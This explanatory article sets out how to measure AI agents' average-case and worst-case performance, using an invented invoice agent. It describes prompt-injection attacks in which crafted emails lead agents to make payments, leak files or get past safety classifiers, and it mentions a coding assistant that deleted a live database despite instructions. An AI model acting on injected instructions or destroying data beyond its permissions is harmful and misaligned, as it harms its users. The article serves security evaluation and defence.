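# Worst-case and average-case performance of AI systems in private, adversarial workflows

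## What average-case and worst-case performance mean for an AI system at work

An AI system's average-case performance is how well it does on its ordinary work. Its worst-case performance is how badly it does on the most damaging input an attacker could give it. The two can differ greatly in the same system, so an organisation that has measured only one may know very little about the other.

In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an AI model that reads supplier emails and the attached invoices, matches each invoice to a purchase order and prepares a payment, which a member of staff later releases. The model handles 950 of 1,000 ordinary invoices correctly. Then somebody sends one carefully written email, and the model prepares a payment to a stranger's bank account. Of these two results, only the 95% resembles a score on a public benchmark, which is a shared set of test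 tasks with a common marking scheme. Adding the crafted email to the test would lower the score only to 94.9% (950 correct out of 1,001).

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, here a mailbox and an accounting program. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it the emails, runs its tool calls and handles errors. The workflow is the whole recurring job of paying suppliers, with the company's own records, tools, permissions and rules.

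The crafted email works by prompt injection, which means it contains instructions that the agent may follow as if its user had given them. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. The scaffold joins the company's instructions and the supplier's email into one text, and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it, with no enforced boundary between the two. Engineers can fix a similar flaw in databases, SQL injection, with queries that never run a customer's data as a command, but David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, that the victim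 is often the agent's own user, because the attack comes from a third party who never touches the system directly.

### An expectation and a maximum

To get an average-case score, a tester collects tasks that resemble the real work, runs the agent on each and takes the mean. Write *x* for one task together with everything the agent reads while doing it, *D* for the distribution of ordinary tasks (which kinds of invoice arrive, and how often), and *s(x)* for the result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average-case score is the expected value of *s* when tasks come from *D*:

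$$\text{average-case score} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(x)\,]$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that estimating average-case performance is often as simple as sampling a few hundred or a few thousand cases. With 1,000 invoices, the 95% figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way.

Worst-case performance replaces the expectation with a maximum. Let *L(x)* be the loss, meaning the harm that follows when the agent processes *x*. The company can count it in money, or simply as 1 if the attacker succeeds and 0 if not. Let *A<sub>T</sub>* be the set of all inputs that the attacker described in a threat model *T* could produce. Then:

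$$\text{worst-case loss} = \max_{x \in A_T} L(x)$$

This is the largest loss on any input within that attacker's reach. The formula no longer includes *D* because how rarely such an email turns up in normal business doesn't matter when the attacker decides to send it.

The maximum loss is much harder to estimate than the mean. Nobody can list every email that a stranger might write, and Carlini and colleagues explain that sampling works well for estimating averages but not for finding the worst case. Testers instead have to search for bad inputs through red-teaming, in which people or software attack their own organisation's system to find its failures. The worst failure they find is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a search that finds no failures may have been too weak to find them.

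Each test situation in such a search is called a scenario. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), builds a scenario from a legitimate task, an environment with data and tools, and a harmful task that the attacker has planted in the data. For the invoice agent, the legitimate task might be to process Tuesday's post, and the harmful task might be to pay money into a new account. A scorer (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the run counts as a success.

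That decision affects the result more than one might expect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) described a public competition in attacking agents, with 41 scenarios. In 32 of them, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged the agent's visible reply, including whether it concealed the action. A company would presumably want to count a payment to a stranger as a failure whether or not the agent mentioned it.

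CAISI reported that in a competition of this kind, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. If loss can only be 0 or 1, the worst case is therefore 1 for all 13, and a buyer cannot use it to choose between them. To choose, the buyer also needs to know how much harm each success would do and how many attempts it took.

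Researchers often work with a quantity that lies between the two formulas. They take ordinary inputs, let an attacker alter each one in the most damaging way that the rules permit, and average the losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A_T(x)} L(x')\Big]$$

Here *A<sub>T</sub>(x)* is the set of permitted alterations of *x*. The formula now includes the attacker, but the result is still an average over inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that this average hides the easiest targets. In an experiment published in November 2026, they gave wrong labels to 1% of an image classifier's training pictures, choosing pictures close to the boundary between two classes. They trained the model with a standard defence, then searched for small alterations that would bring back the original labels. The search succeeded for 91.10%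 of the planted pictures whose wrong label the model had learned. A conventional attack on ordinary pictures, with the same limit on alterations, succeeded for 36.82%. Because Jung and Szyller planted these weak points themselves, the 91.10% does not predict an outsider's success rate, but it is good evidence that an average under attack can look tolerable while particular inputs are far easier to exploit.

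Averaging over attackers' goals also hides differences in harm. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five harmful tasks, and the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. Another was to send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

### Why a worst case needs a threat model

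A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can change and how often they can try. For the invoice agent, the attacker might be an outsider who wants money paid into their own account, knows roughly how the company uses the agent, and can send emails with attachments to the accounts mailbox. This outsider cannot log in to the accounting program or edit the agent's instructions.

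Changing one assumption about the attacker may change the worst case. Suppose the attacker has taken over a real supplier's mailbox and can send emails from a genuine address within an existing correspondence. This attacker can send everything the outsider could and much more, so the set *A<sub>T</sub>* is larger and the maximum can only stay the same or rise. An attacker who can rewrite the company's register of bank accounts does not need a clever email.

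The phrase "worst case" means nothing without a threat model, which describes the attacker a system is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues argue that, without one, claims about a defence are often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A vendor makes such a claim by calling an agent "secure against prompt injection" without saying against whom. Carlini and colleagues also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to treat as secret only small items that the defender can easily replace, such as a key.

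Worst-case performance is a more reasonable basis for planning when the threat model is limited to attackers who plausibly exist, such as someone who emails an accounts department, which anyone with an email account can do. If the threat model assumes an attacker with unlimited powers, it is fair to object that the worst case is too pessimistic to plan around, because the input that causes it may never arrive.

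The worst-case loss also depends on what the agent can do. David C says a successful injection should be assumed to have the same impact as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and recommends safeguards (protections outside the model) that limit the agent's actions by fixed rules. The invoice company could add a check that blocks any payment to an account missing from its supplier register. The crafted email might still mislead the model, but the check would block the payment. This would reduce the worst-case loss under that threat model, even with the same model.

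### Chance, odd invoices and attack

An AI system can fail by chance, without an attacker, because a language model can produce different results when it runs twice on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of successful runs on a task, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)² averaged over all tasks, and 1 means complete consistency. Two invoice agents could both have an average-case score of 95% but differ in consistency. If one always fails on the same 5% of invoices, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 5% chance of failing on any given invoice, its consistency is 0.81. Once the company knows which invoices the first agent fails on, it can send them to a clerk, but it can't tell which of the second agent's invoices to check.

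Unusual but innocent inputs are a separate source of failure. A supplier might switch to another date format, send a credit note in place of an invoice, or really change banks. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by rephrasing instructions, reordering data fields and making tools fail. They then divide the success rate under these conditions by the normal one. If the invoice agent fell from 95% to 76% when suppliers reworded their emails, the ratio would be 0.8. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), based on tests of 14 models, reports that agents often handle genuine technical faults well but have trouble with trivial changes of wording. Innocent causes can do serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

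A deliberate attack differs from both because the attacker is looking for a failure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who can work out where the weak spot lies can target it directly. If a capable attacker with wide powers tries hard to cause a failure and cannot, that is strong evidence against accidental failures as well. Good results on repeated runs and reworded emails give no such assurance about attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues expressly exclude from their study.

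Published guidance also tends to treat the subjects separately. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, issued a best-practice document on evaluations in July 2026. The network excluded red-teaming and agent testing from the document's scope, though it noted that many of the practices apply to agents.

### Where the distinction comes from

Computer scientists described algorithms by their average and worst cases long before modern AI. Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, needs on the order of *n* log *n* steps on average for *n* items, but on the order of *n*² for the least favourable lists. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps on average and a trillion in the worst case. The worst case here is whichever list of that length takes the most steps, whether or not anyone chose it maliciously.

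Research on image classifiers brought deliberate attacks into the study of worst-case performance. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could alter a network's prediction, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "intentionally worst-case". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their method on the average of maxima given above. They credited the general idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on it around 1940.

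In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a network that read handwritten digits had good average-case performance but poor worst-case performance. It was right on 99.2% of ordinary test images and 6.4% of images altered by a simple one-step attack. A network trained on attacked images reached 95.6% against the same one-step attack but 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried, so its accuracy still depended on how hard the attacker searched. These results are from small networks in 2017 and can't be used to estimate an agent's failure rate today. The attacker was also limited to shifting each pixel's brightness by a fixed amount, whereas someone who writes to the invoice agent can compose the entire email.

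### What "private" covers

A workflow is private when no outside tester has seen its data, tools, permissions and rules. At the invoice company, these are the supplier register and years of correspondence, the connection to the accounting program, the sum above which a second person must approve a payment, and the rule for handling a supplier's new bank details. All of them enter the formulas. The correspondence determines *D*, the mix of ordinary tasks, the open mailbox helps determine *A<sub>T</sub>*, and the approval limit affects *L*. A tester without access to these things can only measure how the same model performs in a different job.

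Attackers may know more than testers. A supplier that has worked with a company for ten years knows what the company's purchase orders look like and how its staff answer queries. But an attack does not always require such knowledge. In its January 2025 tests, CAISI took attacks that red-teamers had developed in a simulated office and tried them in simulated travel, chat and banking environments, where they also succeeded.

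## How worst-case performance is measured

One attack test on the invoice agent can produce a failure rate of 4%, 10% or 80%, depending on what the testers count. A company that asks a vendor for "the attack success rate" therefore has to ask what was counted. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in ordinary work, where the agent repeats the same job many times and nobody attacks it.

### Repeating ordinary work

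Mean success, the average-case score defined earlier, estimates how much work the agent will get right. At a mean success of 90%, a company with 1,000 invoices can expect about 100 errors.

A company may also want to know whether the agent will get the same job right every time. Pass^k ("pass hat k") measures this as the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, changes records in a database and has to follow the business's rules. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. That suits code, because a programmer can test ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. But if ten customers ask an airline for the same refund, each of them needs the right answer.

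If every run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* succeed with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. At 90% per run, eight runs in a row succeed only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). Testers who don't know *p* can run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

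Suppose the agent handles an invoice correctly in four runs out of five. Those five runs form ten pairs, and six of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that invoice is 60%.

Two agents with the same mean can have very different values of pass^k. Of the two invoice agents with a 95% average described earlier, the one that always fails on the same invoices has a pass^8 of 95%, and the one that fails at random has a pass^8 of 66%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate to measure consistency alone. This ratio is 1 for the predictable agent and 0.90 for the random one.

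Repeating a test does not correct errors in its scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks, for any number of trials *k*. In some tasks the agent should refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, and the scorer gave an agent that did nothing the same credit as one that correctly refused.

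### The Princeton study of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency score appeared in the previous section, ran models repeatedly to see whether newer ones are also more dependable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench's airline set. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

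Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random word sampling where a model allowed it, but results still varied, which they attributed to causes such as rounding differences and load on the provider's servers. They also tested the agents with five other wordings of each task, changed data formats and a 20% chance of tool failure. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was.

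From these runs they computed twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether outcomes repeat, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action and in the same order, and whether the cost stays stable.
- **Robustness** covers the ratios, introduced earlier, between success under such disturbances and normal success.
- **Predictability** covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and whether that confidence separates successes from failures.
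- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases it rose only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed when they repeated a task they had solved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Agents did become noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate.

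Some of the slow growth may come from the scoring, because most models were already close to the maximum on tool faults and changed formats, which make up two thirds of the robustness score. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The finding about repeated tasks is firmer because it does not depend on how the researchers combined their measures. It also matters most to a company that wants to remove staff from the process. In the study's example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

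### Five ways to count the same attacks

When an attacker is present, the testers count the attacker's successes. Suppose the invoice company's red team writes 20 scenarios, each with its own harmful goal, and makes 50 attempts at each. In one scenario, where the goal is to change a supplier's bank details, 40 attempts succeed. In another, one attempt succeeds. In the other 18, every attempt fails.

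| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success per attempt | How often does one attack work? | 41 of 1,000 attempts | 4.1% |
| Success within 10 attempts | How likely is an attacker with ten tries to reach a given goal? | (100% + 20% + 18 × 0%) ÷ 20 | 6.0% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | How many goals did anybody reach? | 2 of 20 scenarios | 10% |
| Worst scenario | How often does an attack work at the weakest point? | 40 of 50 attempts | 80% |
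| Conditional value at risk, worst fifth | How bad are the weakest parts taken together? | (80% + 2% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 4 | 20.5% |

The rate per attempt is a suitable measure when an attacker sends one email to many companies. If a thousand companies used this agent and received one attack each, with goals in the same mix as in the test, about 41 attacks would succeed. If every attack tried to change bank details, about 800 would succeed. The rate per attempt is also easy to lower without making the agent safer. Adding 20 scenarios that nobody can break would halve it to 2.05% and leave the success rate in the worst scenario at 80%.

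The share of scenarios broken depends on how many attempts the testers make. If they had stopped after ten, they would have had only a one-in-five chance of seeing the single success in the second scenario. A count of broken scenarios therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed, *k*.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. In July 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 5 against Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario and no extra safeguards. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. In tasks where the agent operated a computer through its screen, a similar 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all of the roughly 15 successes were in 1 of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, fourteen times the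 average for these tasks.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the same screen-based tasks, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts when the model reasoned at length before acting and in 6.21% when it did not. But attackers broke 7 of 14 scenarios when it reasoned at length and 9 of 14 when it did not. A difference of two scenarios could be chance, but a buyer who saw only one measure would not know that the ranking was in doubt.

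The figures also apply to only one configuration. When Anthropic reported on the Opus 5 coding test again in September 2026, the results were 2.68% of attempts and 27 of 40 scenarios. This time, a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests could pass a request to another model, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response.

### The worst scenario and the worst fraction

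Of the five results in the table, the 80% comes closest to the maximum in the formal definition of the worst case, because it describes an attacker who knows which scenario is weakest. But it is the highest of 20 measured rates, and the highest rate tends to be inflated by chance. Running the weakest scenario again with fresh attempts and reporting the second result corrects for this.

Conditional value at risk is less sensitive to a single scenario. The term comes from finance, where it means the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. To apply it here, testers sort the scenarios from the highest attack rate *r*<sub>(1)</sub> to the lowest and average the worst fraction *α* of the *n* scenarios:

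$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} r_{(i)}$$

For the invoice agent, the average over the worst fifth of scenarios (four of them) is 20.5%. The average over the worst tenth is 41%, the worst twentieth is a single scenario at 80%, and the average over the whole set is 4.1%. A vendor can therefore make the figure look better by choosing a larger fraction *α*, so the company should fix *α* before it sees any results.

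None of these rates includes the size of the harm. Suppose that in the scenario where attacks succeeded 40 times, a clerk catches the changed bank details, so each success costs the company only €500 in staff time to correct them. In the scenario where an attack succeeded once, that success releases a payment of €200,000. The expected loss per attempt is then €400 in the scenario that looked worst (80% of €500) and €4,000 in the one that looked nearly safe (2% of €200,000). Replacing the rates in the formula above with expected losses corrects the order.

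Even then, an average of losses can hide rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues compute their safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with severity weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure such tail risks, and they recommend treating safety as a hard constraint.

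### From one attempt to a hundred

Vendors often publish a rate for a single attempt, whereas attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability:

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

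This formula can be checked against November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes how Gray Swan measured attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The firm used public contest attacks that had already worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

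| Attempts | Measured | Predicted by independence, same *p* everywhere | Predicted if 37% of scenarios never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker soon breaks the easy ones, and further attempts at those add nothing to the count, while attempts at the hard ones keep failing. The last column of the table shows that just two assumptions can produce such a curve, namely that 37% of scenarios are unbreakable and that each attempt at the others succeeds 7.5% of the time.

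Because (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> is a convex function of *p*, its average over scenarios with different values of *p* is larger than its value at the average *p*. More scenarios therefore survive all *k* attempts than the simple formula predicts. The invoice agent is an extreme case because nearly all the successes came from one scenario. Its average of 4.1% would imply a 34% chance of success within ten attempts, but the table above gives 6.0%.

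*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) supports this explanation with data on individual mathematics problems and harmful requests, each attempted many times. Each one followed the independence formula. The average success rate across them improved far more slowly, in most cases following a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model whose tasks included too few of the very hard cases that produce the power law.

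Opus 4.5's three measurements fit a power law roughly as well as they fit a model in which some scenarios never break, but the two give different results beyond the measured range. A thousand attempts would still break only 63% of scenarios if the other 37% never break, but over 80% if the power law holds. Three measurements are too few to tell which is right, so a company that expects a persistent attacker should run the longer test instead of extrapolating.

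An attacker may not get a hundred attempts. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and that outsiders usually cannot practise on the exact system they are attacking. But detection limits *k* only if someone reads the alerts. An accounts department that does might stop a sender after three strange emails.

Later models score far lower. Anthropic has retired the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 figures because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. On a newer benchmark, which grew out of the earlier public competition with 41 scenarios, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time at one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for the strongest model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The fall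 from 63% to 1.0% does not measure progress, since both the attacks and the number of attempts changed. The 15-attempt rate for a single model, Opus 5, rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September, after Anthropic added scenarios and attacks and began testing with its classifiers switched off.

### What a safeguard costs in legitimate work

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reasonably counts a safe refusal as a failed attack, so an agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero. To distinguish such an agent from one that is both secure and useful, the paper also reports the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks (benign utility) and the share it completes during an attack.

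The false-positive rate most directly complements an attack figure. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) computes it as the share of harmless runs in which the safeguard raises an alert or stops the agent. The paper counts an attack as successful if the harmful action happens before the alert. A company should ask for false positives and lost work separately, because an alert that a clerk clears in ten seconds does much less harm than a payment that never goes out.

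Defences can greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attack detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. The paper also found that most studies of defences for agents' memory report attack success but little or nothing about this drop in ordinary performance.

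*PIArena*, a comparison of defences published in April 2026, shows why attack success and ordinary task completion need to be read together. Without any defence, the agents completed 74% of ordinary tasks. SecAlign++ lowered attack success but also cut task completion to 58%. PromptArmor kept task completion at 74%, but 56% of one type of attack got through. DataSentinel did better against attacks in long documents, but only because it raised so many false alarms on them, and average task completion was 55%.

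Filters may block legitimate work because they react to surface features of a text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences responded to a passage's position, particular trigger words and certain topics, whether or not anyone meant harm. Such a filter might well block a supplier's message that says "please ignore our previous invoice".

Many safeguards give each event a suspicion score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate work, so the attack rate and the false-positive rate are only worth comparing if both were measured at the same threshold. The false-positive rate also depends on what the vendor counted. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of documents and the agent reads ten documents for each payment, about 9.6% of payments will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors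 are independent.

Because attacks are rare, most of a safeguard's alerts can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose the invoice company processes 1,000 genuine invoices a month and receives one crafted email. A safeguard that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 2% of genuine invoices will produce about 21 alerts a month, of which 20 concern honest suppliers. The clerk who reviews them will have good reason to expect the next alert to be a false alarm too.

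## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million. Whether that matters depends on how many requests the system handles in use. If each request fails independently with probability *ε*, then *n* requests produce *nε* failures on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>n</sup>, the same formula as for an attacker's repeated attempts. When *ε* is one in a million, the test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, but a million requests in use produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

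A vendor can therefore regularly see an error that a single customer is unlikely to encounter. At 12,000 invoices a year, the invoice company would see a one-in-a-million error about once in 83 years. A vendor with 10,000 customers of that size would see it about ten times a month. Developers of general-purpose models work at a still larger scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur in public use.

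The invoice company can have the same problem with less extreme numbers. An error that affects one invoice in 10,000 has a 70% chance of occurring there at least once a year, but a test of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of missing it.

### What a result of zero proves

When a test finds no failures, the failure rate may be zero or merely too low for a test of that size. To put a limit on it, testers can ask how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the true rate is *π*, then *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *π*)<sup>n</sup>. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets this probability equal to a small number *α* and solves for the upper limit *π<sub>u</sub>*:

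$$(1-\pi_u)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For *α* = 5%, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. If the invoice agent processes 1,000 invoices without paying a wrong account, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of such payments is below 0.3%, provided that later invoices resemble those in the test. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, which would cost €300,000 at ten cents a run.

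The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. A small test gives a high limit even for a very safe system. The limit is also valid only if the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thorough the detection was. If the scorer overlooks half of the wrong payments, the true limit is twice as high.

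### A zero in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, includes a result of this kind. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each action. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested it with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each ten times. A successful attack would have meant stolen data, financial fraud or similar harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of its Codex agent, which shows that they could work against at least one agent.

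For each Claude model, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.4% (3/720) if all 720 runs are independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike. If each scenario either always succeeds or always fails, the nine repetitions add no information, and the limit is about 4% (3/72). For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 2.3%.

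The 4% figure is safer to use. In Anthropic's July tests of Opus 5 on screen-based tasks, every successful attack came from one scenario out of 14, which is consistent with strong correlation between runs of the same scenario. If the 72 scenarios are a random sample from a larger pool, the figure means that at most about 4% of the pool would break within ten runs. Had one of the 72 broken, the limit would have been about 6.4%, so the difference between zero broken scenarios and one is smaller than it sounds.

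It is also hard to tell from the test how much auto mode itself contributed. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and none could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic itself stated several limits. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested models faced an attack written for it. The firm also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension. The classifier did less well on other attacks. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does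 not eliminate risk" and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (26 August 2026) that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts for different versions of the attack as three of five, three of five and four of five, and repeats Rehberger's caveat that they are not a general success rate.

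Chance cannot explain the gap, even with samples this small. Three successes in five runs are hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 15%, which is well above either limit. Both results can still be correct, because the rule of three limits the success rate only for scenarios drawn in the same way as the 72, and Rehberger built an attack for this particular target. A buyer who reads "0.00%" as a property of the product is applying the limit to situations that nobody sampled.

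### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Counting failures also wastes information. Two emails might each pass ten test runs, although the agent would mishandle one of them once in 20 runs and the other once in 20 billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such differences to predict failures that had not yet occurred. Their method, published in February 2025, starts from the elicitation probability of a query *x*, which is the chance that one output sampled from the model in response to *x* shows the unwanted behaviour *B*:

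$$p(x) = P(\text{output shows } B \mid x)$$

Testers can estimate the probability of a failure by sampling many outputs and counting the failures. They can calculate the probability of a specific output without sampling, however small it is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so testers with access to those probabilities can multiply together the ones for each successive piece of the output.

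From the elicitation probabilities of *n* queries, Jones and colleagues defined two kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the largest of them. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$\text{worst-query risk} = \max_{i \le n} p(x_i) \qquad \text{aggregate risk} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. If the invoice agent receives 100,000 emails and has a one-in-100,000 chance of mishandling each, the worst-query risk is tiny but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases in their data where aggregate risk was high although no single query was likely to cause a failure. Worst-query risk is also narrower than the worst case as defined at the start, because it covers only the queries that happen to arrive.

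To forecast either risk, testers need to know how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as more queries arrive. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the conversion spreads out the very small probabilities. They then sort the test queries by score and work out, for each of the ten highest, what share *S* of all test queries scored at least that much. Among 1,000 queries, the top score has a share of 1/1,000 and the tenth highest has a share of 1/100. Through these ten points they fit a straight line:

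$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

To forecast for *n* queries, they extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard shapes as the number of draws grows. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel shape by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy doesn't prove that this shape applies, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

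The line implies that if the worst query has a probability of 10<sup>−*z*</sup> of causing a failure, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides *z* by the same factor. Suppose the invoice company tests 1,000 emails. The tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong payment (*z* = 6), the most dangerous has a one-in-10,000 chance (*z* = 4), and the eight between them lie on the same line. The factor is 6/4, or 1.5.

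| Number of emails | *z* | Chance that the most dangerous email causes a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
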